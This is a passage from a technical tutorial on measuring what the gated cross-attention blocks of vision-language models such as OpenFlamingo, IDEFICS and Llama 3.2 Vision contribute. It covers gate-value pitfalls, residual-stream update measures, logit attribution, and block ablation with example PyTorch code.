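The sign of a gate is just as arbitrary, because tanh(−α) = −tanh(α), so flipping the sign of α and of every entry in W_O leaves the update unchanged. A negative gate therefore doesn't mean that the block subtracts or suppresses the image. The sign a gate first takes depends on the random initial weights, as we saw from the gradient at zero. Alayrac and colleagues rightly plotted absolute values, because signed values would cancel in any average across blocks.

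Adding the norm of W_O to the comparison helps, but it isn't enough, because W_O can trade scale with the value matrix W_V in the same way. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* makes the general point that the value and output matrices of an attention layer act only through their product. In a gated block, the gate is a third factor in that product. A weight-only measure that survives all these exchanges is, for one head,

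s = |tanh(α_attn)| · ‖W_O W_V‖

where W_O and W_V are that head's own parts of the two matrices and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is a better number to plot against depth than the gate. All the blocks receive the same visual tokens, so s is roughly comparable between blocks of one model. It still leaves out the length of the residual stream, and the actual visual tokens may lie in directions that the matrices stretch or shrink more than average.

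The overall level of Llama's attention gates depends partly on the scale of the layer that produces the visual tokens, which further complicates comparing s between models. Llama normalizes its keys but not its values, so doubling the norm of every visual token would double every head's output while leaving the attention weights essentially unchanged. Halving all the attention gates would cancel that doubling.

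### How training divides the scale

If the function doesn't determine the gates, the details of training must. Weight decay is one of them. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* writes the training objective for two matrices A and B that act only through their product as

L(AB) + (λ/2) (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

with transposes left out. Doubling A and halving B leaves the first term alone and changes the second, so the penalty decides how the two share the scale.

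The gate tanh(α) and the output matrix W_O both scale a block's output. Suppose a block needs the gate times the norm of W_O to equal 8. A gate of 0.2 with a norm of 40 achieves this, and so does a gate of 0.8 with a norm of 10, but the penalty α² + ‖W_O‖² is about 1,600 in the first case and 101 in the second. On its own, this penalty therefore strongly favors large gates and small matrices, because increasing the single scalar α adds little to the penalty.

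In practice, AdamW doesn't minimize this penalty. At each step it shrinks every parameter subject to decay by the same small fraction, while updates from the loss counteract the shrinkage at a speed limited by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0001, AdamW can move α and each entry of W_O by about 0.1 in 1,000 steps. The entries of IDEFICS's matrices start with a typical size of 0.02 by default, so W_O could grow several times over while the gate is still small. A different learning rate or initialization could therefore produce a model of the same quality with quite different gates.

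How to interpret a gate value depends on whether weight decay was applied to the gates. Alayrac and colleagues applied a decay of 0.1 to all trainable parameters outside the Perceiver Resampler, which as worded includes the gates. At their learning rate, an α with no gradient from the loss would shrink by about 0.001% per step, and by over 99% in 500,000 steps. If a gate is still large at the end of such a run, gradients from the loss probably counteracted the decay for much of it. Without decay, a gate can keep the value it reached early in training even if its block is no longer useful.

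For OpenFlamingo, Gao and colleagues report a weight decay of 0.1 "on the dense cross attention layers" without saying whether that includes the gates. Anyone interpreting the size of the gates should first check how the training script groups parameters for the optimizer, which shows whether the decay applies to them.

### Saturated gates and per-channel gates

The tanh compresses large values of α. The gate is 0.76 at α = 1, 0.96 at α = 2, and 0.995 at α = 3. Two blocks with α at 2 and 3 look far apart in the raw parameters, but the factors that scale their updates differ by only about 3%, which is a good reason to report gate values instead of α.

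Saturation can also make a training curve misleading. At α = 2, the slope of the tanh is 0.07, so a step in α changes the gate only 7% as much as the same step would at α = 0. The curve flattens, but the block's influence may still be growing through W_O and W_V.

In a model with per-channel gates, multiplying a gate value by some factor and dividing its row of W_O by the same factor leaves the update unchanged. A residual stream with 4,096 components therefore allows 4,096 independent rescalings per sublayer. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative gates from cancelling in an average, but the average can still misstate the size of the update. If the raw output is (10, 1) and the gates are (0.1, 0.9), the update is (1, 0.9), with a length of about 1.3. The root mean square of the gates is 0.64, and multiplying that by the raw output's length gives 6.4, almost five times the actual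 length. The estimate is too high because the small gate multiplies the large component. Residual streams often have a few components much larger than the rest, so this case is plausible.

### Attention gates and dense gates

Each gate has the same value for every word, so it can't determine when the model relies on visual context. *Flamingo Code Walkthrough*, a guide to OpenFlamingo's source, repeats a common but inaccurate description when it says the gates allow the model to learn when to do so.

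Averaging a block's two gates hides the difference between them. A block with an attention gate of 0.05 and a dense gate of 0.7 has the same average as a block with both gates at 0.375, but the first block might mostly be processing text.

Dense gates could plausibly open for reasons unrelated to images. Gao and colleagues noticed that the loss on their interleaved web pages fell very slowly after an initial improvement. They suspect that most words on those pages are predictable without the image, so the loss mainly reflects how well the frozen language model fits unrelated paragraphs. If so, much of the training signal pushed the dense sublayers to adapt the language model to web text, and a large dense gate would be weak evidence that the layer uses visual information.

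A layer can have a large visual effect even when its attention gate is small, because the dense sublayer can amplify the small change that cross-attention makes to its input. The dense sublayer also processes any visual information that earlier blocks added to the residual stream.

### Conclusions that gate values do support

If a gate is exactly zero, its sublayer adds nothing for any input, as long as the raw output is finite. If every attention gate is zero, no image content can reach the text. A gate close to zero doesn't guarantee a small update, since a gate of 0.01 on a raw output of length 1,000 still gives an update of length 10.

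Exact zeros are rare after normal training, because the gradient on α at zero almost never vanishes. If every gate in a supposedly trained model is 0.0, the likely cause is a loading error. Gates that the loader doesn't find under the expected names may keep their starting value of zero, and the model will then write fluent text unrelated to the image.

Training curves show when a block came into use, because a sublayer first contributes when its gate starts to rise. Logging all the gates adds almost no overhead (48 numbers for OpenFlamingo-3B, 16 for the 9B), and it is worth logging the lengths of the updates too. The order in which the gates open is weak evidence of which blocks matter most in the trained model.

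Comparing checkpoints from one training run is also reasonable, because the matrices change too gradually to reach an arbitrary new scale between nearby checkpoints. They can still drift, however. If an attention gate rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while the norm of W_O W_V falls by a quarter, s stays the same. A change of sign is more informative, because it means the gate passed through zero or very close to it, so the sublayer contributed almost nothing at some point between the two checkpoints.

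The number format can make this comparison misleading after fine-tuning. Alayrac and colleagues stored their trained parameters in 32-bit precision, and Gao and colleagues used 32-bit or mixed precision. Some people fine-tune with the parameters themselves in bfloat16, where neighboring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. An optimizer step of 0.0001 on an α in that range is lost to rounding. With steps of that size, an α that starts from zero gets stuck at about 0.03. Unchanged gates after such a run may reflect only rounding, even if the blocks around them have learned something new.

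## Measuring what each block adds to the residual stream

A block's updates are a more reliable measure of its contribution than its gate values are. For example, halving a gate value and doubling the output matrix it multiplies leaves the block's update on any given input unchanged.

### Length and direction

At one text position, let x be the stream that enters a block, a the attention update, y = x + a the stream after it, and m the dense update. Multiplying the outputs from the earlier hooks by the gate values gives a and m, and one more hook on the block's input records x. That is enough to compute

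relative update size, attention = ‖a‖ / ‖x‖

relative update size, dense = ‖m‖ / ‖y‖

cosine with the incoming stream = a · x / (‖a‖ ‖x‖), or the same with m and y

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied the same measures to text-only models. Dividing by the length of the stream makes sense because the later sublayers normalize their input, so what matters to them is mostly how far an update turns the stream. An update at right angles to the stream turns it by about 6 degrees if its relative size is 0.1, and by about 27 degrees if it is 0.5.

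Csordás and colleagues read a cosine near zero as a sign that a sublayer adds something new, a negative cosine as a sign that it erases what is already in the stream, and a positive cosine as a sign that it strengthens what is there. They caution that models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so the cosine may not separate these cases so neatly. They also note that an update that erases one thing while adding another gets a negative cosine, which doesn't show the addition. For example, if the stream is (10, 0) and the update is (−1, 1), the cosine is −0.71, even though the update adds as much to the second component as it removes from the first.

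The ratio should be computed at each position before averaging, because otherwise a few positions where the stream has a very large norm dominate the result. In many LLaMA-style models, the stream's norm is far larger at the first token than anywhere else, so it's best to leave that token out. Positions with no image to attend to should also be left out of the attention average. It helps to average separately over the image marker, ordinary words and the last position of the prompt, since a block that acts mainly at the marker would look inactive in an average over a long caption. Error bars should come from resampling whole images, because the words of one caption are not independent observations.

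A few oversized components can also distort the ratio. Suppose one component of the stream is 100 and all the others together have length 10. An update of length 5 among the others is about 5% of the length of the whole stream but half the length of the others. The next sublayer's normalization has a learned weight for each component. Multiplying the update and the stream by those weights before taking their lengths shows how much this distortion matters.

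In text models, most updates are small relative to the residual stream. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports that in the OPT family the stream is much longer than the updates and nearly orthogonal to them, except in the first layer. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B the stream grows rapidly with depth, while the sublayers' outputs grow more slowly. Relative update size stays fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rises again in the last few layers. These results are a convenient baseline for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, which uses Llama 3.1 70B as its language model. However, they come from ten grade-school math problems, and the curve may be different for captions.

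The frozen sublayers next to a gated block, measured on the same inputs, are a better baseline for what the block adds than an absolute threshold.

### Why a large dense update is weak evidence of vision

The dense sublayer reads all of y, and most of y may be text. After "a dog on the", it can raise the probability of "beach" or "sofa" without using the image. In OpenFlamingo-9B it also has nearly all of the block's weights, so its update could easily be larger than the cross-attention update even in a block that adds almost no visual information.

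In OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, only the dense sublayer adds anything at positions before the first image, so its update there depends entirely on the text. Comparing the update's length before and after the image is therefore a simple check. If the lengths are similar, length is a very poor measure of what vision contributes. A clear difference would only suggest a visual contribution, because the text before an image also tends to differ from the text after it.

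The attention update has a milder version of the same problem, because part of it may be nearly the same for every image. Measuring either update therefore requires a control in which only the image changes.

### Subtracting a substitute image

The *image-specific update* is the difference between a block's update with the real image and its update with a substitute, for the same incoming stream. Write v for the real visual tokens and v′ for the substitute's. Then

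δa = a(x, v) − a(x, v′)

δm = m(x + a(x, v)) − m(x + a(x, v′))

and the image-specific update of the whole block is δa + δm.

For example, suppose the attention update is (3, 4) with the image and (3, 3) with the substitute. The difference, (0, 1), has length 1 and the full update has length 5, so the image-specific part is a fifth as long as the update. If the stream has length 20, the relative size of the update is 5/20 = 0.25 and that of the image-specific part is 1/20 = 0.05.

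The subtraction has to be between vectors, not lengths. Updates of (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, but their difference is (−1, 1), which has length of about 1.4. The ratio can exceed 1 if the substitute produces an update in a very different direction, so it isn't a true fraction.

Now suppose the same block's dense update is (6, 8) with the image and (6, 7.5) with the substitute. With the image, it is twice as long as the attention update, but its image-specific part has length 0.5, half that of the attention sublayer. Ranking the sublayers by update length would therefore put them in the wrong order. The dense sublayer can also have the larger image-specific part, because it is nonlinear and can amplify a small visual change in its input.

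In IDEFICS, a short function computes both updates for any set of visual tokens:

```python
def block_updates(block, x, visual, mask, has_image):
    a = block.cross_attn(
        hidden_states=block.input_layernorm(x),
        key_value_states=visual,
        attention_mask=mask,
    )[0]
    a = block.alpha_cross_attn.tanh() * a * has_image[..., None]
    m = block.mlp(block.post_attention_layernorm(x + a))
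    return a, block.alpha_dense.tanh() * m
```

The block receives `mask` as `image_attention_mask` and `has_image` as `cross_attention_gate`. With the real visual tokens, x + a + m should match the block's recorded output up to rounding, which is worth checking before trusting any difference.

Holding the incoming stream x fixed isolates what the block itself brings in from the image. If we instead ran the whole model twice, once with each picture, the two streams would already differ by the sixth block because of the first five. The sixth block's updates would then differ even if its own cross-attention contributed nothing, because its dense sublayer would be processing different inputs. However, holding x fixed leaves out any further processing of visual information that earlier blocks added, which may be a large part of what a late dense sublayer does.

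If x comes from the run with a dog photo and v′ from a cat photo, the block receives a combination that never occurs in normal use. Repeating the measurement with x from the cat run shows whether the result depends on the mismatch. The first block doesn't have this problem because no visual information has entered the stream yet.

### Which substitute to use

A plain grey square is the easiest blank image to make, but the vision encoder may give it features unlike those of any photograph. The difference between the block's updates for the photo and for the blank image will then include everything that photographs have in common, which overstates how much the block responds to this particular photo.

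Using mean visual tokens as the baseline avoids the need for an unusual picture. In a model with a resampler, each of the 64 tokens comes from its own learned query, so it makes sense to average each one separately over many images. Llama 3.2 Vision has no resampler, so each patch position needs its own average, over images of the same size and layout. But averaging shortens vectors, so that two unit vectors at right angles, for example, have a mean of length 0.71. In OpenFlamingo, shorter tokens give shorter keys and therefore flatter attention. IDEFICS rescales its keys, which largely removes that effect, but its values still shrink.

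Substituting another real image keeps the input realistic, but the difference then reflects both images. If the photo shows a dog and the substitute shows a cat, δa may contain "more dog" and "less cat" in unknown proportions. When the two image-specific parts are equally long and orthogonal, their difference is √2 times as long as either, so it overstates the size of the photo's part by about 40%. A substitute that also shows a dog understates the size because whatever the two images share cancels out.

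The best way to measure the size of a block's contribution is probably to run the block on about 20 random real images with x fixed, and subtract the average of those updates. This keeps every input realistic and reduces the overstatement to about 2%. It also takes little compute, because only the block has to run again. A matched pair of images, such as two photos of the same sofa with a dog in one and a cat in the other, is better for finding out what a block conveys.

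A slightly cropped copy of the original image is a good extra control. Cropping changes the visual tokens a little but barely changes the content, so it shows how much of the difference comes from irrelevant detail.

### Reading an update as words

An update's length doesn't reveal its content, but one way to examine the content is to convert the update into its effect on the model's word scores. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) points out that, in models with visual tokens in the sequence, the final residual stream is exactly the initial vector plus every later update. Gated blocks only add more terms to that sum.

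The model turns the final stream r into logits by normalizing it and multiplying by an output matrix. In the LLaMA models, the normalization divides r by its root-mean-square s and multiplies each component by a learned weight γ. If s stays at the value it had in the actual run, this is a linear operation, and each update u contributes its own share to the logit of word t:

contribution of u to logit t = w_t · (γ ⊙ u) / s

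where w_t is the row of the output matrix for t and ⊙ multiplies component by component. This is *direct logit attribution*. The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same final steps to the whole stream at an intermediate layer, as though the network ended there.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the useful quantity is the difference between two words' logits. To illustrate, we can use the attention updates from the example above, with γ = 1 and s = 2, and output rows of (0.5, 2) for "dog" and (1, −1) for "cat".

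| Vector | "dog" | "cat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update with the image, (3, 4) | 4.75 | −0.5 | 5.25 |
| Update with the substitute, (3, 3) | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Image-specific update, (0, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The full update raises the logit of "dog" relative to "cat" by 5.25, but 3.75 of that also appears with the substitute. The picture accounts for the remaining 1.5, which multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by about 4.5. Attribution on the raw update would have overstated the block's visual contribution by a factor of 3.5.

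People often list the ten words that an update raises most. It is easy to read too much into this list, because even a random vector has a top ten, and in models with this kind of normalization, shrinking an update a thousandfold doesn't change the list. A word list should always come with the update's relative size and the list for a substitute image.

*Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (2024) splits LLaVA's attention output at the last position into one vector per head and input position, each weighted by its attention, and projects the vectors onto the vocabulary. The same split is simpler in a gated block. The vector that a head adds for a visual token is the attention weight times tanh(α_attn) · W_O W_V vⱼ, and this second factor depends only on the image. Before weighting, one picture therefore gives a fixed set of vectors, 512 per block in OpenFlamingo-9B (8 heads times 64 tokens) and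 2,048 in IDEFICS-9B, and the text affects only their weights. An analyst can project the whole set once and then check which vectors the words of a question attend to.

The common technique of applying the logit lens to visual tokens in LLaVA-style models doesn't carry over to gated models, because their visual tokens never enter the residual stream. In OpenFlamingo-9B, visual tokens have 1,024 components, while the output matrix takes vectors with 4,096.

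### Why early updates read poorly

Direct logit attribution treats a block's update as if it went straight to the output matrix. An update from the first block of IDEFICS-9B still has to pass through all 32 frozen layers, which can greatly change its effect on the output. Only one frozen layer follows the last block of OpenFlamingo-9B, so the method's estimate should be much closer to that block's real effect. An early block may therefore affect the output even if the words the method links to its update make no sense.

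Text models show the same pattern. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the logit lens starts to approach the model's final prediction only from about the middle of the network. The results for visual content are less uniform. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies the lens to visual tokens in the sequence. Tokens on a plate become readable as "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward, while "hat" and "bowl" rank at the top from the earliest layers. These few examples are not a survey of objects, but they show that readable content does not always begin at the same depth.

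Late layers are not always readable either. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) projects the five heads with the highest attribution scores in each example. Most of these heads carry content related to the answer, but some influential ones don't correspond to recognizable words.

The text position of an update matters as much as the block's depth. An update at one position contributes directly only to the prediction of the next token. In the prompt "What animal is this? Answer:", a block might add all its information about the dog at the word "animal". Its direct effect on the answer would then be zero, because the information can reach the last position only through the frozen self-attention layers. Direct attribution does not measure such indirect effects. Measuring them requires an intervention, such as switching the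 block off or patching its activations.

### Published measurements

The broadest study of residual-stream updates in vision-language models is *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (Xi, Tian and colleagues, 2026). It covers attention and feed-forward updates in 15 models from the Qwen-2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT families, all of which put visual tokens in the text sequence. It uses two scores for the sequence as a whole rather than relative update size. The first, RID, measures novelty by combining the change in effective rank (roughly, how many directions the stream's vectors spread over) with the share of the updated stream that lies outside the directions it occupied before the update. The second, MixIG, rises when the vectors at different positions become more evenly similar to each other.

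| Update | RID | MixIG |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Feed-forward | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian noise in place of the attention update | 0.61 | −0.80 |
| Attention with random weight matrices | 0.44 | −0.50 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that attention mainly rearranges information already in the stream, while feed-forward sublayers add new directions. The scores fit this, but RID partly reflects the size of the update. Its second component can't exceed the length of the update divided by the length of the new stream, so a short update scores low on it whatever its direction. Xi and colleagues partly address this with a control that used noise matched to the statistics of the attention update, which still scored 0.61.

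RID also uses the absolute change in effective rank, so it can't distinguish expansion from compression. The difference matters because *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that in two text-only models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, feed-forward sublayers lower effective rank by about 7% at the layer it calls the bottleneck, and attention raises it by about 5%. The two results may well be compatible, since a sublayer can add new directions and still leave the vectors more concentrated overall. But the claim that feed-forward layers expand the representation is too simple to carry over to another architecture.

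Extending the self-attention result to gated blocks would be especially risky. Self-attention in Xi and colleagues' models averages over vectors computed from the same stream, including those for visual tokens. Gated cross-attention takes its values from outside the stream, so there is no particular reason to expect it to score low on novelty.

A limited search found no published update sizes for the gated blocks of Flamingo, OpenFlamingo, IDEFICS or Llama 3.2 Vision. Two 2025 papers on Llama 3.2 Vision measure related quantities. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* examines cross-attention weights, and *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* trains linear probes on the states of individual layers. The generative vision-language models covered in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation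 Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) connect the vision encoder to the language model through a bridge module, as LLaVA does. Alayrac and colleagues wrote in 2022 that understanding what the added layers do to the model would take further work, and that still seems true of this basic measurement.

The missing result is a table with one row per gated block, giving the relative update size of each sublayer, the image-specific part of that update, and the same sizes for the frozen sublayers on either side, all measured on a stated set of captions and questions. The experiment needs a modest amount of memory, since IDEFICS-9B takes about 18 GB in 16-bit precision and the hooks can compute the lengths during the forward pass instead of storing activations. OpenFlamingo-3B would give the most detailed curve. It has 24 gated blocks, as many as the Flamingo-3B model in the published gate plot.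 A researcher could plot OpenFlamingo-3B's gates and relative update sizes side by side to see whether they rise together.

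## Switching blocks off to find which ones matter

A block can add a large image-specific update that the later layers never use. To find out whether the model relies on an update, we have to remove it and see how the output changes. In *gate-zero ablation*, we set a gate to zero, which completely removes one sublayer's update without changing any other weight. If the language model stayed frozen during training, setting every gate to zero restores the original text model.

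### Ways to switch off a block

| Intervention on one block | What the block still adds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention gate to zero | A dense update computed from the incoming stream alone | Does the model need what this block's cross-attention adds? |
| Dense gate to zero | The attention update | Does the model need the extra feed-forward processing here? |
| Both gates to zero | Nothing | Does the model need this block at all? |
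| Another image's visual tokens | Updates of normal size for the wrong picture | Does the model need what this block takes from this picture? |

Closing the attention gate changes the dense update too. The block adds a + m(x + a) to the stream when the gate is open and m(x) when it is closed. Closing both gates removes m(x) as well, so both versions are worth running. Suppose closing the attention gate lowers a benchmark score by 2 points and closing both lowers it by 10. Most of the loss then comes from dense processing that doesn't need this block's own access to the image. That processing might adapt the language model to captions, or it might use visual information from earlier blocks.

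Giving one block a different image is the most specific of the four methods because it changes only the part of the block's update that depends on the image. Closing the gate also removes the part that is the same for every image. The later blocks were trained with that constant part present, so the score may fall only because it is missing. The drawback of a swap is that the substitute image adds information of its own. If seven blocks receive a dog and one receives a cat, a wrong answer may mean that the cat image caused the error, not that the model needed information about the dog from that block. Averaging over several substitutes helps, as it did when measuring updates.

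Gaussian noise is a poor substitute for the same reason a grey square is. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for corrupting images and text without Gaussian noise.

In IDEFICS, the following code closes the gates of any chosen blocks and restores them afterwards:

```python
from contextlib import contextmanager

@contextmanager
def blocks_off(model, off, attn=True, dense=True):
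    blocks = model.model.gated_cross_attn_layers
    saved = []
    with torch.no_grad():
        for i in off:
            for name, close in (("alpha_cross_attn", attn),
                                ("alpha_dense", dense)):
                if close:
                    p = getattr(blocks[i], name)
                    saved.append((p, p.clone()))
                    p.zero_()
    try:
        yield
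    finally:
        with torch.no_grad():
            for p, old in saved:
                p.copy_(old)
```

Running the model inside `with blocks_off(model, [0, 1, 6, 7]):` leaves only the four middle blocks of IDEFICS-9B active. To swap the image for one block, a hook can replace the visual tokens just before they reach that block's cross-attention:

```python
def use_tokens(other):
    def pre(module, args, kwargs):
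        kwargs["key_value_states"] = other
        return args, kwargs
    return pre

handle = block.cross_attn.register_forward_pre_hook(
    use_tokens(other_tokens), with_kwargs=True)
```

Calling `handle.remove()` ends the swap.

### Attention knockout needs changes

Most work on models like LLaVA uses a different tool, *attention knockout*, which stops chosen positions from attending to chosen others. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adopted it from research on how text models recall facts. They set the mask entry for each blocked pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives that pair an attention weight of zero.

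In self-attention this works well. A question word that can no longer attend to the image still has the other words to attend to, and the softmax shares the weight out among them. In a gated block the visual tokens are the only keys. If we mask all of them, the softmax has nothing left to attend to, and the result depends on how the code writes the mask:

- With true minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero and usually gives NaN.
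- With the lowest finite number the format allows, the mask swamps the real scores, and every visual token gets equal weight.
- With −10,000 added to each score in 32-bit precision, almost nothing changes, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

In the last two cases, the block keeps adding image information while the experimenter believes it is off. The safe method is to leave the mask alone and set the attention output to zero. Zeroing the output at every position is the same as closing the attention gate. A hook can also zero it at only some positions, such as the words of the question or the last token of the prompt, which a gate can't do.

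Masking only some of the visual tokens has a subtler problem, because the softmax shifts their attention weight to the tokens that remain. If three tokens have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values simplified to the numbers 10, 2 and 0, the head's output is 6.6. Masking the first token raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 1.5. If we instead keep the weights and set the first token's value to zero, the output is 0.6. Masking therefore removes the first token's contribution and also multiplies what the others add by 2.5. This also happens in self-attention, but there the text positions absorb some of the weight.

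Zeroing the value avoids the shift but can leave the update unusually small. Replacing the value with its average over many images is a reasonable compromise. When a resampler has mixed information from different parts of the image into each token, none of these methods removes a particular object, and painting over the object in the photograph works better.

### Which blocks to remove together

Removing one block at a time is the obvious first experiment, and it can give a very misleading answer. Imagine a model with two blocks, A and B, that scores 80 with both and 40 with neither. It might work in either of two ways:

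| Blocks left on | Either block is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 80 |
| A only | 80 | 40 |
| B only | 80 | 40 |
| Neither | 40 | 40 |

In the first model, A and B give the language model the same information. Removing either one alone does not lower the score, so single removals suggest that neither block matters. In the second, B might depend on something that A added. Removing either one lowers the score by 40 points, and the two losses add up to 80 points, twice what the blocks contribute together.

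Removing a *window* of neighbouring blocks reveals redundancy between blocks that are close in depth. Cumulative removal starts at one end and takes out one more block each time. Starting from the input side shows how late the image can first enter without hurting performance, and starting from the output side shows the last block at which the model needs image input. A *keep-only test* leaves a chosen set of blocks on and switches off the rest to check whether that set is enough.

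IDEFICS-9B, OpenFlamingo-9B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B have eight blocks each, which gives 256 possible on-off combinations. With short answers and a few hundred questions, one GPU can run them all. The results include every single-block removal, window and keep-only test. They also give each block's *Shapley value*, which is its average effect over every order of adding the blocks. In the table above, though, that average is 20 for every block in both models, so it should accompany the other results rather than replace them.

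### Llama 3.2 Vision 90B

The most direct published test of which gated blocks matter is in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, by Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026). Most of the paper is about models that put visual tokens in the text sequence. To see whether their findings carry over to gated cross-attention, they ran keep-only tests on Llama 3.2 Vision 90B Instruct, using the first 5,000 questions of each benchmark.

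A configuration file for this model on Hugging Face lists 100 layers, 20 of them gated, at positions 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 98. The range from 10 to 65 therefore contains 11 gated blocks, at positions 13 to 63, and leaves out nine. The range from 15 to 65 excludes the block at 13, so it contains half of the 20. In the numbering of the original 80-layer language model, the block at 13 comes just before layer 11, and the block at 63 comes just before layer 51.

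| Blocks left on | Number | Multiple choice | Short answers | CV-Bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 10 to 65 | 11 | 108.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 103.5 |
| All others | 9 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| Positions 15 to 65 | 10 | 104.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| All others | 10 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 44.6 |

Each score is a percentage of the intact model's score. The multiple-choice category covers MMBench in English and Chinese, MME and SEED-Bench, which test general perception and reasoning. The short-answer benchmarks are GQA and VQAv2. CV-Bench tests visual grounding and spatial understanding.

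Palacios and colleagues describe this experiment as selectively activating the cross-attention layers instead of fine-tuning some of them. The phrase "kept trainable" in the results captions seems to be carried over from their fine-tuning experiments. One caption also lists 50 of 100 cross-attention layers in use, but the correct count is 11 of 20. In this model's code, a cross-attention layer is the whole gated block, so the test probably removes the dense sublayers along with the attention.

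The middle blocks are enough to keep the model working. Switching off nine of the 20 blocks removes nearly 8 billion parameters without lowering the average score. The difference is still very large in the fairer comparison, which has ten blocks on each side.

Removing the outer blocks does affect individual scores, even though the average is 103.5. The short-answer score falls by 3.2% and CV-Bench by 3.3%, but a gain of 8.5% on multiple choice more than offsets both losses. It is unclear why removing blocks helps on multiple choice. The outer blocks might push the model towards longer answers when the benchmark expects a single letter. But CV-Bench is also multiple choice and its score fell, so answer format can't fully explain the results.

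The two ranges differ only in the block at position 13, so the table also shows what that block adds in two settings. With the ten later middle blocks on, adding it raises the short-answer score from 94.3 to 96.8 and CV-Bench from 93.6 to 96.7. With only the nine outer blocks on, adding it raises the short-answer score from 45.0 to 48.0 but barely changes CV-Bench, which goes from 50.5 to 50.1. The block's contribution to CV-Bench apparently depends on the blocks that come after it.

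The overall scores of 39.5 and 44.6 are not comparable in the same way, because the first averages seven benchmarks and the second averages five, leaving out both versions of MMBench. Models without an image do especially badly on MMBench, so omitting it probably raises the second score.

Palacios and colleagues also removed blocks cumulatively from the input side and from the output side, on six benchmarks. If they used those curves to choose the ranges, the keep-only scores for the middle blocks are slightly inflated, because both experiments used largely the same benchmarks. "Middle" is also a loose label for a range that covers about half the network's depth. They were more precise for LLaVA-7B, where they blocked the image in a moving window of five layers and found the largest drop around layer 8 of 32.

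### Comparing with the text-only floor

A model can answer many visual questions without seeing the image. It can guess that a banana is yellow, and it will often guess correctly when a question has only two options. The score it reaches without images is the *text-only floor*. An ablation result means little until we know this floor, so we can't take 39.5 to mean that the outer blocks contribute about 40% of the model's performance.

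A model's floor, the score it gets without images, differs greatly between benchmarks. Palacios and colleagues ran seven other models without images. On ScienceQA, they still scored between 64 and 74%, so an ablation that removed their vision entirely would still leave a fairly high score. On NaturalBench, none scored above 0.1%. On COCO captioning, they scored between 0.6 and 9.1, while most scored more than 100 with the image.

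Llama 3.2 Vision is missing from the no-image results, so its own floor is unknown. The other models give a rough guide if we divide each one's score without the image by its score with it:

| Benchmarks | Llama, outer 9 blocks | Llama, outer 10 blocks | Other models, no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA and VQAv2 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 51 to 60 |
| CV-Bench | 50.5 | 50.1 | 57 to 79 |
| MME and SEED-Bench | | 38.4 | Roughly 45 to 55 |

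The CV-Bench range leaves out Cambrian-8B, which scored 8.4 with the image and 33.7 without it. The lower score with the image is almost certainly due to a problem with answer format.

With only its outer blocks, Llama does worse than these other models do with no image, so its score of 39.5 isn't evidence that the outer blocks convey anything useful about the picture by themselves. They may do harm by adding vectors that the rest of the network can't use without the middle blocks. Llama may also score lower than the other models when it has no image, since an instruction-tuned model may reply that it can't see an image instead of guessing, and a benchmark counts that reply as wrong.

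One more run, with the same questions and all 20 blocks off, would settle this. A member of Meta's Llama team confirms in mariboo's discussion thread *Extracting language model only* that Llama 3.2 Vision without an image is just its language model, so the floor is that text model's score on the questions alone. This run would take less compute than any row of the keep-only table.

With the floor in hand, there is a better scale for the results:

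share of the visual gain = (ablated score − floor) / (intact score − floor)

Palacios and colleagues use this scale in their plots for the other models, with 1 for the intact model and 0 for the model with the image removed from every layer. Suppose that removing the image left Llama with 55% of its intact score on the short-answer benchmarks. The middle 11 blocks would then keep (96.8 − 55) / 45, or 93%, of the visual gain, so a 3.2% loss in score would be a 7% loss in visual gain. The outer nine would be at −22%.

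### Do image-heavy tasks lose more?

For a further check, Palacios and colleagues gave each benchmark an *image reliance* score:

image reliance = (score with image − score without) / score with image

They averaged it over four models (InternVL2-8B, OneVision-8B, Cambrian-8B and Pixtral-12B) and compared the average with the advantage of Llama's middle blocks over its outer blocks on the same benchmark. The rank correlation is 0.73 (p = 0.007). A correlation of that size has that p-value when there are about 12 benchmarks, so this comparison must include some that are not among the seven in the keep-only results.

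This correlation is useful, but it doesn't by itself show that being in the middle matters. If the middle blocks restore the full score and the outer blocks leave the model unable to use the image, the middle blocks' advantage on each benchmark is close to the intact score minus the text-only score, as a share of the intact score, which is how image reliance is defined. Comparing any set of blocks that restores use of the image with any set that doesn't should therefore give a strong correlation between advantage and image reliance, wherever the first set lies.

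The correlation suggests that the damage is mostly to the model's visual ability. If leaving only the outer blocks on had severely damaged its language ability, scores on the benchmarks that need no image would have fallen just as much, and the correlation would be weak.

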